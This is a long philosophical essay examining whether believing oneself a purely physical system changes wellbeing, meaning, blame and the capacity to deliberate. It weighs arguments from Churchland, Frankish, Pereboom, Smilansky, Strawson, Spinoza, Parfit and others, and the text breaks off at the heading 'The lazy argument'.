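# Whether understanding oneself as a purely physical system affects wellbeing and agency

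## What it means to understand oneself as a purely physical system

Physicalism is the view that everything about a person, including the mind, is physical. Its traditional rival is dualism, the view that the mind or soul is distinct from the body. The ancient Greek philosopher Democritus reportedly taught that only atoms and the void exist, and in eighteenth-century France d'Holbach and La Mettrie described human beings as elaborate machines. People who apply physicalism to themselves have a mechanistic self-understanding, which means they regard themselves as wholly physical mechanisms, whatever they think about free will.

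Believing that one is a purely physical system might make people content, make them despair, or leave them much as they were, and it might change how they choose and act. These effects are hard to determine, partly because "I am a physical system" can express several beliefs that do not imply one another.

Suppose Ana is lying on the sofa after work, remembers how stiff she felt yesterday, and goes for a run. A traditional dualist would say that her immaterial mind made the decision and her body carried it out. Physicalists agree that no immaterial mind was involved, but they disagree about how much of the ordinary account, in which she decided to run because she remembered feeling stiff, is still true.

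### Physicalism, reductive and non-reductive

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) borrows an illustration from the philosopher David Lewis. A dot-matrix picture can be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots and gaps, so two pictures cannot differ in symmetry unless their dots differ. Physicalists think minds depend on physical facts in the same way, so physicalism is true of a world only if every physical duplicate of that world is a duplicate of it in all respects. If physicalism is true of Ana's world, an exact physical copy of that world would include her wish to go running. Most philosophers think this condition is necessary for physicalism but not sufficient, because some dualists accept it too. These dualists hold that mental facts are distinct from physical facts but necessarily accompany them.

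Reductive and non-reductive physicalists agree that Ana wanted to run, but they disagree about how her wish relates to her brain. Reductive physicalists hold that wanting to run is a certain type of brain state, much as light is a form of electromagnetic radiation. Non-reductive physicalists doubt this because a creature with a very different nervous system might also want to run. They conclude that the wish cannot be identical to one particular kind of human brain state, though every instance of it still depends entirely on something physical.

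Physicalism also does not imply that physics supplies the only real explanations. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism and Associated Doctrines* points out, other sciences can study patterns in the physical world that physicists do not study. "She ran because she was tired of feeling stiff" can therefore be a good explanation of a physical event. The definition of physicalism does not rule out such explanations, though someone who hears "you are only atoms" may think it does.

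### Eliminativism and illusionism

Eliminative materialism, or eliminativism, is the view that some or all of the mental states common sense speaks of, such as beliefs, do not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* uses two historical cases to explain how elimination differs from reduction. When physicists learned that light is electromagnetic radiation, they still held that light exists. When doctors stopped explaining mental disorders by demons, they found nothing in their new theories that could sensibly count as a demon, so they dropped the idea. Eliminativists expect us to drop the ideas of belief and desire for the same reason.

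Paul Churchland (1981) made the best-known case for this in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*. He starts from the claim that common-sense psychology is a theory whose laws people use every day without stating them. One of these laws, which covers Ana, is that a person who desires an outcome, believes a certain action would produce it, and is able to perform that action will perform it, barring conflicting desires or preferred strategies. Churchland compares such laws with Newton's law that a body of mass *m* under a net force *f* accelerates at *f*/*m*. Newton's law relates physical quantities through numbers, while the psychological law relates states of mind through propositions, the things people believe or want to be true.

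Churchland argues that this theory is probably false because it sheds almost no light on mental illness, sleep, memory, creative imagination or the ability to catch a ball on the run. It does especially badly with learning. If learning consists in storing and manipulating beliefs, the theory cannot explain how infants learn to do this in the first place. The theory has also stagnated. People today explain one another's conduct about as well as Sophocles did, and they explain fewer things this way, since few now attribute anger to the wind. Nor do its categories show any sign of fitting into the account of human beings emerging from physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience. Churchland likens its position to that of alchemy when modern chemistry was taking shape.

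Churchland argues that Ana can't prove her wish to run exists by looking inward. When people introspect, they describe their inner states in concepts they have learned, which may be wrong, and people were once just as certain that they saw the heavens turn. The mature science he imagines would describe Ana as passing through a series of complex brain states, and the sentence "I want to go for a run" would capture only a small part of them.

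Defenders of common-sense psychology answer that a theory may be incomplete without being false, that common-sense psychology has inspired productive research, and that its everyday success in predicting behaviour needs explaining. Another objection is that eliminativism refutes itself, which bears on whether anyone can deliberate while accepting it. In 1981 Churchland concluded only that common-sense psychology is a serious candidate for elimination. The comparison with alchemy shows that familiar and useful concepts can turn out to describe nothing, but not that belief is one of them. The argument depends heavily on what neuroscience will eventually find.

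Illusionism is the view that phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality that experiences appear to have, only seems to exist. Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, compares explaining consciousness to explaining apparent mind-over-matter powers. One could revise physics to make room for the powers, explain them by known forces, or work out how the trick is done. Illusionists take the third approach to consciousness. They accept that Ana has sensory states, that these carry information about her lungs and legs, and that they affect what she does. They deny that these states have the simple, private, indescribable quality they seem to have on introspection. An illusionist can still accept that people have beliefs and desires, so Ana still has her reasons for running. On this view, the burning in her chest at the second kilometre is a real state that slows her down,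 but she misrepresents its nature when she attends to it.

### Determinism, fatalism and free will

Nothing said so far depends on whether Ana could have stayed on the sofa. Determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one possible future, raises that question. If determinism is true, the state of the world in 1900, together with the laws, already entailed that she would go for a run this evening.

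Physicalism does not entail determinism. It is a claim about what exists, and a world of purely physical things could still contain chance. Melnyk, in *From Materialism to Physicalism*, notes that if physicalists define the physical by reference to current physics, their view "may well not be deterministic", because on some serious interpretations of quantum mechanics the basic laws are statistical. Other interpretations are deterministic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* reports no agreement on whether determinism is true or even whether anyone could find out. Determinism could also be false in a way that would not comfort a person who fears it. If a few particles in some region of space appeared without a cause once every thousand years, determinism would be false, but the worry about human action would remain.

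Fatalism is the view that an outcome will come about whatever one decides or does. On that view Ana would have ended up running even if she had resolved to stay at home. Determinism has no such consequence, because her decision is itself one of the steps by which the past leads to the run; without it the evening would have gone differently. Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis, in *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*, put the logical point in symbols. Let P₀ stand for the past state of the world, L for the laws, P for the present state, and □ for "necessarily". Determinism is then

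□[(P₀ & L) → P],

which places the necessity on the link between the past and the present. The stronger kind of fatalism treats the past and the laws as themselves necessary, and the present as necessary in consequence:

(□P₀ & □L) → □P.

A determinist, unlike a fatalist of this kind, can say that a different past in which Ana was not stiff would have led to a different present.

Bypassing is the idea that a person's deliberation makes no causal difference to what the person does. It resembles fatalism, but it concerns how an action comes about more than the outcome. If Ana's deliberation were bypassed, something other than her thinking would move her legs. Determinism does not entail this either. The *Causal Determinism* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case of Ted, who sees that the football is on, recalls other pleasant Saturdays, feels thirsty and goes to the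 fridge for a beer. The immediate causes of his action look like good reasons for it. Physicalism does not imply bypassing, since a reductive physicalist who identifies Ana's wish with a brain state can count that state among the causes of her run. Even an eliminativist, who gives up the word "wish", can agree that the processes in her brain while she lay there made the difference.

Free will sceptics hold that nobody has the kind of freedom that would make them deserve blame or praise, so Ana would deserve no credit for her run and no blame for skipping it. Many people become sceptics because they accept determinism, but scepticism does not depend on determinism. Eddy Nahmias, in *Intuitions about Free Will, Determinism, and Bypassing* (2011), objects to treating determinism as the only possible threat to free will. Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true.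 A compatibilist may accept that the state of the world in 1900 entailed Ana's run and still say that she went freely, because she went for her own reasons and nobody forced her. Ana can therefore be a physicalist and a determinist and still believe in free will without contradiction.

### Wellbeing and agency

"Wellbeing" covers several things that psychologists measure separately. Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of how their life is going, which researchers usually measure by asking for a rating. Momentary feeling is how good or bad a person feels at a given time, which researchers can sample by prompting people several times a day. Meaning in life is the sense that one's life makes sense, has a purpose or matters. One of these can change while another stays the same. Someone who gives up belief in a soul might find life less meaningful for a while without any change in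 mood, so a study that measured only mood would miss the effect.

Agency also divides into several parts. The sense of agency is the feeling of causing one's own actions and their effects, such as Ana's feeling that she is the one moving her legs. Perceived control is a person's belief that they can influence what happens in their life, such as Ana's belief that exercise will improve her health. Self-efficacy is the narrower belief that she can carry out a particular task, such as running five kilometres. Researchers can also observe effort and choice instead of asking people about themselves, by recording how long they keep at a task and which option they take. Ana might lose some of her sense of agency and still run every evening, or report full control over her life and never exercise.

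Experiments on these outcomes usually compare the average scores of two groups. A standardised effect size, written *d* or *g*, is the difference between those averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. A *d* of 0.2 means the averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, so the two groups' scores overlap heavily.

### Despair, contentment or little change

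People who expect a mechanistic self-understanding to cause despair think it takes away something that a bearable life needs. Under determinism, the fear is of being a marionette, moved by physical causes that began long before one's birth. Eliminativism may threaten a greater loss. The *Eliminative Materialism* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who wrote that the collapse of common-sense psychology would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species". Fodor was writing about the loss of a body of understanding, not about unhappiness. But if the physical view does lead to despair, studies should find that people who adopt it see less meaning in their lives, feel less in control and make less effort.

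The opposite prediction is that people who see themselves as purely physical systems will be more content. If nobody is the ultimate source of their actions, then guilt, resentment and regret may weaken considerably, and people may stop demanding the impossible of themselves. Evidence for this prediction would include less blame and self-reproach, and perhaps greater satisfaction with life.

Churchland and Frankish, who hold the most radical views, both support the prediction of little change. Churchland thought that even a complete scientific victory over common-sense psychology "need not have any sensible effect on common practice", because old habits persist unless there is a practical need to drop them. Frankish argues that accepting illusionism does not alter how experience seems, just as knowing about a visual illusion does not make it vanish, though meditation or hypnotic suggestion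 might weaken the effect. Both described these psychological expectations while arguing about something else, and neither tested them, though they are specific enough to be proved wrong.

It is hard to choose among the predictions mainly because writers often cite a study of one belief as evidence about another. Most of the relevant research is about belief in free will or determinism, and much less is about physicalism or eliminativism. Participants may also take away a different idea from the one researchers intended. Nadelhoffer and colleagues tested this in two studies with 585 participants. In one, people read about a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything, including John's decision to have French fries at lunch. They then rated statements that misread determinism: that John would have chosen fries whatever he wanted or believed, that he would have ended up with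 them whatever he tried to do, or that he could have chosen otherwise with the whole past unchanged. Across both studies, 81 per cent of participants misread determinism.

That figure may include some people who were not confused, since a reader who understands determinism and thinks it rules out free will could agree with the statement that it is not up to John whether he eats fries. It may also miss some people who were confused, because each participant in the French-fries study saw statements about only one kind of mistake and might have made another. Even allowing for large errors, the result makes it hard to learn how determinism affects people from their reactions to a description of it. A participant who reads that science has disproved free will and then gives up early on a puzzle may have concluded that trying makes no difference. That would be evidence about fatalism or bypassing.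 Ana believes neither if she thinks that her wish to run was a state of her brain and that it got her off the sofa.

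## Philosophical arguments for despair and for contentment

Someone who says it is depressing to be a purely physical system may mean that despair is warranted, as grief is after a death. Or they may be predicting that people who accept the view will feel despair, whether or not it is warranted. People do not always feel the emotions that the facts warrant. A passenger who knows the accident statistics can still be terrified on a safe flight, and a lifelong smoker can feel no alarm at a real danger. Claims that the view is a relief are ambiguous in the same way. Philosophers can argue about which emotions are warranted, but only evidence can show what people will feel, and several of the best-known arguments shift from one kind of claim to the other.

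### Meaning and purpose

Gregg Caruso and Owen Flanagan are philosophers who accept that people are wholly physical and who think many people will find this hard to bear. Caruso and Flanagan (2017), in *Neuroexistentialism*, present the resulting anxiety as a third wave of existentialism. Kierkegaard, Dostoevsky and Nietzsche feared that God might not guarantee morality and meaning, and Sartre and Camus, writing around the Second World War, feared that human goodness could not guarantee them either. The new anxiety comes from science. On what Caruso and Flanagan call the humanistic image of persons, humans have free will and a soul, are not animals, survive death and bear God's likeness, while morality and meaning come from beyond nature. The scientific image rejects all of this. Darwin had already placed humans among the animals, and neuroscience leaves the soul with no work to do. The argument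 runs roughly as follows:

1. Most people's sense that life has a point rests on the humanistic image.
2. Evolutionary biology and neuroscience show that this image is false.
3. So people who absorb the science will become anxious about whether life has a point.

The conclusion is a prediction, and showing that the anxiety is warranted would require a further premise, that life can have a point only if something outside nature gives it one. Caruso and Flanagan reject that premise. They support the prediction by mentioning that most American adults believe in a non-physical soul that governs behaviour, and that Americans are still fighting over whether schools should teach Darwin. This suggests that many people hold beliefs they will resist giving up, but not how they would feel afterwards. The humanistic image also combines several beliefs, so a widow who gives up hope of seeing her husband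 again may grieve over the afterlife but care very little about what neurons do.

Sartre thought that people have radical freedom and found this disturbing, because it makes them fully responsible for the meaning of their lives. Caruso and Flanagan think that people today are disturbed by the possibility that they lack such freedom. If both beliefs can produce the same anxiety, it may depend as much on people's temperament and circumstances as on what they believe.

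Eddy Nahmias, in a chapter of the same book, disputes the first premise. He thinks most people are "theory-lite", meaning that they have no firm theory of what the mind is made of and will accept any account that makes sense of what matters to them. If a neuroscientist told Ana that her decision to go running was a pattern of activity in her brain, she might find this interesting and go running anyway. Nahmias thinks this calm reaction is both common and correct. Surveys could test whether it is common, but whether it is correct is a philosophical question.

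Flanagan's own answer to the anxiety is a project he calls eudaimonics, after *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's word for flourishing. It is an inquiry into how material beings can flourish knowing that the material world is the only one. Flanagan starts from the fact that people already find their lives worthwhile because of particular things in them. In his profile *The Philosopher*, the journalist John Horgan lists some that Flanagan mentions: love, family, friendship, beauty and the chance to make the world better. None of these requires a soul, so someone who stops believing in souls still has these reasons to find life worthwhile.

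That is a good argument against the claim that physicalists must despair, but they may still have lost something. Flanagan tells people who want more than this that they are "still in the grip of an illusion". The widow may agree with him and still miss her husband as much as ever. It also does not follow from the argument that physicalists will be happy, since Caruso and Flanagan distinguish flourishing from happiness, and a person's mood depends on much besides philosophy. Horgan reports that Flanagan's life was in turmoil for medical and personal reasons when he published his book on the subject in 2002.

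In *Finding Meaning in the Age of Neurocentrism*, Mette Leonard Høeg looks for reassurance in literature. She argues that Virginia Woolf's *The Waves* and Robert Musil's *The Man Without Qualities* combine a materialist picture of human beings with humanist ideas of freedom and ethics, and that readers have admired them for generations. The novels show that a writer can make a materialist picture of human beings moving. But readers may love *The Waves* without coming to think of themselves as material things, so the popularity of these books is weak evidence about how that belief affects people.

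Alex Rosenberg takes a more radical position in *The Atheist's Guide to Reality* (2011). He is an eliminativist who denies even that thoughts are about anything, and he holds that life has no purpose and that no moral judgement is true. He calls his view "nice nihilism" because he thinks natural selection disposed nearly everyone to cooperate and to care for others. He argues that this disposition does not depend on believing in moral truths, so people who become nihilists will remain about as nice as they were. He also thinks that mood depends on brain chemistry rather than on conclusions about the universe, and he advises readers whose gloom persists to try an antidepressant.

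Rosenberg cannot say that contentment is warranted, because on his view nothing is. He predicts only that accepting nihilism will change little. His evolutionary premise only partly supports this prediction, because natural selection also left people prone to jealousy, dread and hostility towards outsiders, so it does not guarantee that niceness will prevail. If he is right that conclusions about the universe have almost no effect on how people feel, his arguments will neither depress readers nor console them.

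### Free will, blame and credit

Libertarian free will is the power to have chosen otherwise even if everything before the choice, including one's own character, had been exactly the same. Saul Smilansky thinks nobody has this power but most people should keep believing they do. In *The Reality of Free Will* (2024), he first agrees with compatibilists that people can have real control over their actions without libertarian free will, and that such control is enough to justify blame and moderate punishment. He describes a junior manager who regularly parks in spaces reserved for disabled drivers. When a disabled colleague confronts him, the manager cannot excuse himself by saying determinism made him the sort of person who parks there, because he understands the rule, is not acting under compulsion, and nothing stops him from moving the car.

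He also thinks it is shallow. A man spends the best years of his life in prison for a crime that he committed deliberately and after reflection. By compatibilist standards he has no excuse at all. Yet circumstances beyond his control made him the person who would commit it, and Smilansky compares his life to a trap, one in which society knowingly holds him. Achievements look no better from this distance. Ana's months of training and her faster times become merely an "unfolding of the given", and the credit for them is not ultimately hers. The argument then goes:

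1. Without libertarian free will, people's worth and achievements are much shallower than they suppose.
2. If people fully understood this, many would become cynical or nihilistic and lose respect for themselves and others.
3. So it is better for most people to keep the illusion of libertarian free will.

The first premise is about what is warranted. A compatibilist can reply that Ana's pride in a run is warranted as long as she ran because she cared about running, even if she did not create her own character. Smilansky allows that libertarian free will may be incoherent, in which case nobody could have had the deeper kind of worth. He maintains that its absence still matters greatly and calls this an existential paradox. But if that kind of worth is incoherent, it is hard to see why lacking it should make Ana's pride less warranted.

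The second premise is a prediction, and the policy of preserving the illusion depends on it. Smilansky's main evidence comes from the classroom, where philosophers find it hard to convince students of compatibilism. He says that students who give up libertarian beliefs typically deny moral responsibility altogether. That may well be true, but students who deny moral responsibility in a seminar need not be any less happy or kind afterwards. Smilansky recognises that the question of whether people are worse off without free will is "both ethical and psychological". On the psychological side, he gives reasons to fear that they are, but only studies of people who have stopped believing in free will could show whether that fear is justified.

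P. F. Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), doubted that any theory could dislodge blame in this way. He described the "reactive attitudes", such as resentment, gratitude, hurt feelings and forgiveness, which respond to the good or ill will that people show one another. If a stranger treads on Ana's foot because the bus lurches, her foot hurts but she has nothing to resent. The philosopher Paul Russell explains that the stranger is excused because there was nothing wrong with his will. Small children and deranged people are exempt more generally. Others adopt an "objective attitude" towards them, treating them as people to look after or control rather than reason with.

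Strawson's essay can be used to make a bleak argument. Friendship and adult love consist partly of reactive attitudes. Someone who regarded everyone as a mechanism would take the objective attitude to everyone, and so would have no friendship or love in the full sense. The Open University's teaching material on Strawson adds that people who lived this way would lose our present concept of a person.

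Strawson did not think determinists had to live like this. He argued that we exempt people because they are immature or abnormal in some way, whereas determinism, if true, applies to everyone, and it cannot follow that everyone is abnormal. A normal adult who insults Ana therefore shows her ill will whether or not his insult had causes from before his birth. Strawson also thought people could not give up the reactive attitudes altogether. McKenna and Russell, in *Perspectives on P.F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment"*, quote his later statement that such attitudes are "naturally secured against arguments" that would show them to be unjustified.

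Readers disagree about which of these points Strawson's argument depends on. In *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, Pamela Hieronymi describes two common interpretations. On one, Strawson claims that human psychology makes it impossible to abandon the reactive attitudes altogether. On the other, he makes a conceptual point, that nobody can criticise a whole practice in terms that get their meaning from that practice. She observes that neither interpretation would lead a reader to expect Strawson to accuse his opponent twice of a kind of contradiction, as he does. Only the psychological interpretation yields a prediction, namely that people who become determinists will go on resenting and loving much as before. This is plausible for the attitudes as a whole, but people do resent a bully less when they learn that his father mistreated him. A determinist might come to see many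 more people in that way without becoming isolated.

Derk Pereboom, a free will sceptic, thinks people would be better off without attitudes that presuppose that someone deserves blame. In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), he argues that sceptics should give up resentment, indignation and guilt for this reason. They can keep love, which does not imply that anyone deserves anything, as parents' love for a newborn baby shows. Someone who has wronged a friend can still feel sorrow and resolve to do better without thinking that he deserves to suffer. Sceptics can also find fulfilment in their projects. If Ana hopes to finish a marathon and does so, she has what she hoped for even if she deserves no praise. In their chapter of *Neuroexistentialism*, Pereboom and Caruso conclude that scepticism may well improve people's wellbeing and relationships, because it would tend to remove a destructive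 form of moral anger.

Pereboom's point about love is convincing, and it answers the fear that sceptics must treat their friends as machines. Gratitude and respect are harder cases. In *Further Thoughts on Compatibility Dualism*, Smilansky (2025) argues that respecting people means treating them according to their intentions, efforts and actions, not only in whatever way has the best consequences. If Ana's sister gives up a holiday to nurse her, Ana may feel that she owes her sister something, not just that she is lucky to have her. Pereboom would keep the thankfulness and the joy but drop the idea that the sister deserves praise. People will disagree about whether this keeps everything that matters or fails to recognise the sister's sacrifice.

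Pereboom and Caruso's hope that scepticism will reduce anger is also partly a prediction. A sceptic ought to stop believing that a driver who cut him up deserves to suffer, but he may still get angry and shout. Anger may also be useful, for instance by making a victim's complaint hard to ignore, in which case losing it could do harm as well as good.

Spinoza had described how such a change might come about more than three centuries earlier. Proposition 6 of Part 5 of the *Ethics* (1677) holds that the mind has more power over its emotions, and suffers less from them, in so far as it understands all things as necessary. The proof draws on what he believed he had already established:

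1. Everything that happens is necessary and follows from an endless chain of causes.
2. People love or hate a thing more when they imagine it acting freely than when they see it as one link in such a chain.
3. So someone who understands things as necessary will feel less strongly about them.

Spinoza gives two examples. People who lose something valuable grieve less once they see that nothing could have saved it. And nobody pities babies for being unable to walk, talk or reason, because everyone regards infancy as natural and necessary. He says people would pity babies if most people were born as adults and only a few as babies.

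The first example is familiar, since much of the pain of regret comes from going over what one might have done, and a person who truly believes there was no alternative has less to go over. But believing that something is necessary can also take away hope, as it does for a patient who learns that nothing will stop her illness. The example of the babies supports Spinoza less well than he thought. In his imaginary world, infancy would have causes just as it does in ours, but it would be rare, so perhaps people accept what is normal more readily than what is necessary.

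Spinoza also held that the past could not have been different, whereas an ordinary determinist can still wish that it had been. If the reasoning weakens hatred, it also weakens love of other people, and not everyone would accept losing some of one to reduce the other. Spinoza accepted that ordinary passions would weaken, and he expected understanding itself to bring a steadier joy.

Unlike most of the other arguments, his includes some guidance on how to test it. He writes that the knowledge that things are necessary has more power the more a person applies it to particular things they picture distinctly and vividly, and he appeals to experience to confirm this. If he is right, relief should come to people who practise seeing their own disappointments as necessary, and merely agreeing that determinism is true should do very little.

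### The self and death

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), found comfort in giving up a different belief. Many people assume that each person has, or is, a deep self that either continues or does not, whatever happens to their memories and character. Parfit denied this. He thought that a person's survival from one year to the next consists only in physical continuity and in psychological connections, as when someone remembers an earlier experience or carries out an earlier intention. One need not be a physicalist to accept this, though physicalists have no soul available to play the part of the deep self. His reasoning about death can be set out as follows:

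1. Death seems terrible largely because it seems to end a deep self.
2. There is no deep self, only a web of connections between experiences.
3. Death breaks the more direct of these connections and leaves others, since people will remember the dead person and may act on their advice.
4. So death is less bad than it seems.

Parfit reported that before he changed his mind, his life had seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end. Afterwards the walls disappeared, and he cared less about the rest of his own life and more about other people.

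Mark Johnston argues in *Human Concerns Without Superlative Selves* (1997) that ordinary concern for oneself never rested on a theory about deep selves. If Ana wants to see her daughter grow up, she will miss this by dying next year, whether she has a deep self or only a web of connections. This reply seems right about many of people's reasons for wanting to live. It is less effective against someone who fears a unique inner subject ceasing to exist, because that fear does appear to involve the belief in a deep self that Parfit rejected.

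Parfit found his view of personal identity liberating, but he said that others might find it depressing, and he expected never to lose entirely the intuition he had argued against. His argument may therefore justify relief that some people never feel. Buddhist monks who reject a lasting self seem an ideal group for testing whether this view reduces the fear of death, and in one study Tibetan monastics feared death more than the other groups did.

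### Consciousness and the badness of pain

If experiences lack the felt quality they seem to have, as illusionists hold, why should suffering matter? Kammerer (2019), in *The Normative Challenge for Illusionist Views of Consciousness*, presses the question although he is himself an illusionist. He describes a man named Piotr who wakes every night to an hour of the worst pain imaginable. Piotr cannot move or speak, and by morning he has forgotten everything, with no lasting effect on his mind. The hour still seems very bad, and it seems bad because of how it feels. So:

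1. The felt quality of pain is enough by itself to make a situation bad.
2. If illusionism is true, no pain has this felt quality.
3. So if illusionism is true, pain is not bad in the way people think it is.

If only felt qualities can make things good or bad, illusionists must conclude that nothing has any value. If other things can too, such as the frustration of a desire, then pain is still bad but probably less bad than people suppose, and the same goes for torture and factory farming. An illusionist can avoid both conclusions by rejecting the first premise, but Kammerer thinks this raises a problem. He imagines Andrei, whose brain and reactions match Piotr's exactly during the hour but who feels only bliss. If pain is bad because of a physical pattern of dislike and frustrated desire, Andrei's hour should be as bad as Piotr's, which Kammerer finds very hard to accept.

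Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, responds that such cases are misleading. To imagine Piotr's pain, Frankish recalls the worst pain he has known and supposes that it also has a special private quality. If illusionism is true, the pain he recalled was a complicated set of bodily and mental reactions that was already terrible, and the private quality is only a theoretical gloss. He then considers the reverse case, someone who has the felt quality of pain but none of the reactions. This person would not be tense or afraid, could think calmly, would not want relief and would not even believe that he was in pain. Frankish cannot imagine that such a condition would be excruciating. For him, pain is bad because it seizes people's attention, disrupts their thoughts and makes them desperate for it to stop.

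This is a good reason to think that illusionists can go on caring about pain. Kammerer also worries about how they know that pain is bad, since they hold that introspection misleads people about their own states. But introspection might be wrong about what pain is and still reliable about whether it is bad. Frankish points out that when Hippocrates denied that epilepsy was a divine affliction, he did not deny that people had seizures. People who believed it was divine were similarly wrong about its nature but right that it was dreadful to have.

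Kammerer's challenge is about value, not mood, so even if it succeeded it would not show that illusionists will be unhappy. Frankish notes that believing in illusionism does not make pain any less distressing, and a nihilist in pain will presumably still seek treatment. The greater risk may be to how people treat others. Galen Strawson, a fierce critic of illusionism, hopes the idea never spreads outside universities, because he takes it to imply that nobody has ever suffered. The problem may also affect ordinary physicalists, since Kammerer (2024) argues in *Sentientism Still Under Threat* that every plausible physicalist theory of consciousness has to include some illusionism.

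Katalin Balog, a physicalist who rejects illusionism, fears that the view would lead people to think of themselves as clever robots with no inner life, and so to lose their sense of human worth. Frankish answers that illusionists do not want people to stop talking about what their experiences are like. He compares introspection to a computer screen, which lets the owner do useful things without knowing what the circuits are doing. He finds illusionism liberating because it frees people from the idea that each lives in a private world that nobody else can enter. Parfit had said something similar about his glass tunnel. Both men describe relief from loneliness more than from guilt or fear, and a questionnaire about mood might not detect that benefit.

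Paul Churchland went further than Frankish and hoped that people would one day change the way they introspect. His 1985 article *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States* starts from the fact that training changes what people perceive. A wine expert can pick out a dozen components where a novice just tastes red wine, and a conductor hears parts of a chord that other listeners miss. Churchland had already argued in 1981 that introspection relies on learned concepts, and he expects neuroscience to supply finer ones than common sense has. He thinks that with enough practice people could learn to perceive their brain states as brain states, and that this would make their inner lives richer. He and his wife Patricia, also a philosopher, already talk about their moods in those terms.

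The analogy is imperfect because wine tasters become skilled by checking their guesses against the bottle, while someone trying to notice a change in her own brain chemistry usually has nothing to check against. Better instruments might solve this problem, but perceiving more would not always mean enjoying more. A person who could follow every stage of a panic attack might be fascinated by it, or might still panic and just notice more of what was happening. Churchland gives a reason to expect that physical concepts need not impoverish a person's inner life. Testing whether they improve it would require studying people who have used them for years, because someone new to the theory would still be introspecting with the old concepts.

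## Whether a person can deliberate while believing every choice is physically caused

Suppose Ana, a determinist, is choosing between a run and the sofa. She believes that the past and the laws of nature allow only one of them. Some philosophers think she contradicts herself by trying to decide, because weighing two options involves taking both to be possible. Such a contradiction need not make anyone unhappy or idle. But if these philosophers are right, a determinist could be consistent only by no longer making decisions, and nobody gets through a day without making some.

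### Open alternatives

Kant wrote in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that a rational being can act only under the idea of freedom. A person who thought an outside force had put a conclusion into her head could not regard it as one she had reached for a reason. Kant concluded that people must take themselves to be free whenever they reason about what to do, but he did not think this proved that they are free.

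Peter van Inwagen, who believes in free will and thinks determinism would rule it out, supplied the best-known premise for a charge of inconsistency. Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, discusses the argument at length. In outline:

1. Anyone who deliberates about whether to do A or B shows by doing so that she believes she can do A and believes she can do B.
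2. If determinism is true, she can do only one of them.
3. So a determinist who deliberates, and who understands what determinism implies, has inconsistent beliefs.

The first premise concerns what deliberators believe, and those beliefs may be false. In *Metaphysics*, van Inwagen (2009) describes John, who is wondering whether to leave a room and does not know that the door is locked. John cannot leave, but he can deliberate about leaving because he thinks it is possible.

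Many determinists reject the second premise. A compatibilist may say that Ana can run if she would run were she to choose to, which can be true even if determinism is. Chevarie-Cossette (2020) concludes in *Sceptical Deliberations* that the argument threatens only leeway sceptics, people who think they never have real alternatives, and not determinists in general. A determinist who believes that determinism leaves her real alternatives has consistent beliefs, and can be rational even if compatibilism is false. Nor does the argument threaten people who are undecided. A man walking to work can choose one street over another without having any belief about whether it is open, as long as he has no reason to think it is blocked.

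Caruso denies that people have free will, and he offers himself as a counterexample to the claim that determinists cannot deliberate. One morning he considered the weather and the people he might meet, and chose his clothes accordingly, while believing that causes beyond his control determined what he would put on. He says he is surer that he deliberated and that he held this belief than he is of any philosophical argument to the contrary. This is good evidence that a determinist can deliberate, but his opponents can say that he did so irrationally. Caruso himself accepts that nobody can rationally deliberate about whether to walk or fly home while believing that humans cannot fly.

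### Two doors

Derk Pereboom and the philosopher Dana Nelkin defend the determinist by suggesting that, to someone making up her mind, "I can" may mean only "for all I know, I will". Ana cannot work out in advance what she will do, because she has no access to the state of her neurons or to the laws that govern them. Under Pereboom's openness condition, which Caruso adopts, a rational deliberator must not be certain that she will take an option or certain that she won't, and she must not believe that taking it would conflict with anything she regards as settled. Ana meets this condition while believing that her choice has sufficient causes, because she does not know which choice they will produce.

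Van Inwagen had already described a case that challenges this answer. A woman is in a room with two doors and believes that one is locked and impassable, but she does not know which. For all she knows, she might leave by either door, yet it seems she cannot rationally deliberate about which door to leave by. Nelkin observes that she can deliberate about which handle to try, which is a different question. A determinist seems to be in the same position with every choice, since she thinks that all her options but one are closed and does not know which one is open.

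Pereboom responds by adding a condition about efficacy. To deliberate rationally between two actions, a person must believe of each that if deliberation led her to judge it best, she would, under normal conditions, do it on that basis. The woman in the room does not believe this, because if she decided on the locked door she would not be able to open it. Ana does believe that she would go for a run if she concluded that was best, and that she would stay in if she concluded she needed a rest. Both beliefs can be true in a deterministic world, just as it can be true that a dry match would have lit if someone had struck it, even though the past ensured that nobody did.

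*Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2019) objects that Pereboom still has not explained what separates the determinist's case from those in which deliberation is irrational. The phrase "under normal conditions" is vague, and someone could ask why a locked door does not count as normal. Still, the two women's cases clearly differ, because the woman in the room would fail if she chose the locked door, whereas nothing would stop Ana from acting on whichever decision she reached.

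Chevarie-Cossette thinks the difference is real but does not fully solve the leeway sceptic's problem. His example is Skye, who is choosing between a run and a swim and believes she is unable to do one of them. He argues that people make decisions in order to plan, and "I'll go for a run, though perhaps I can't" is a poor basis for a plan. Once Skye has decided, she can predict that she will run and infer that she can, but there is a short gap between the decision and the prediction. The gap is sometimes long, as when Skye promises to visit her mother in a fortnight but suspects for a week that she won't go. During that week she has to think that she may be unable to go, whereas an ordinary person in her place can think "I may not go, but I can".

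Someone who defends Skye can reply that she is unable to go only in the sense that the past and the laws may rule it out. A plan is bad if it would fail when followed, and Skye has no reason to think that about the visit. That seems enough to show that she isn't irrational. The example is more worrying psychologically, because a person who expects to let her mother down has an excuse ready if she tells herself that whatever she does will have been the only thing she could do. Chevarie-Cossette notes that a leeway sceptic may see little point in resisting something she has predicted she will do. If she stops resisting for that reason, she makes a mistake that the Stoics' critics were already encouraging more than two thousand years ago.

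### The lazy argument

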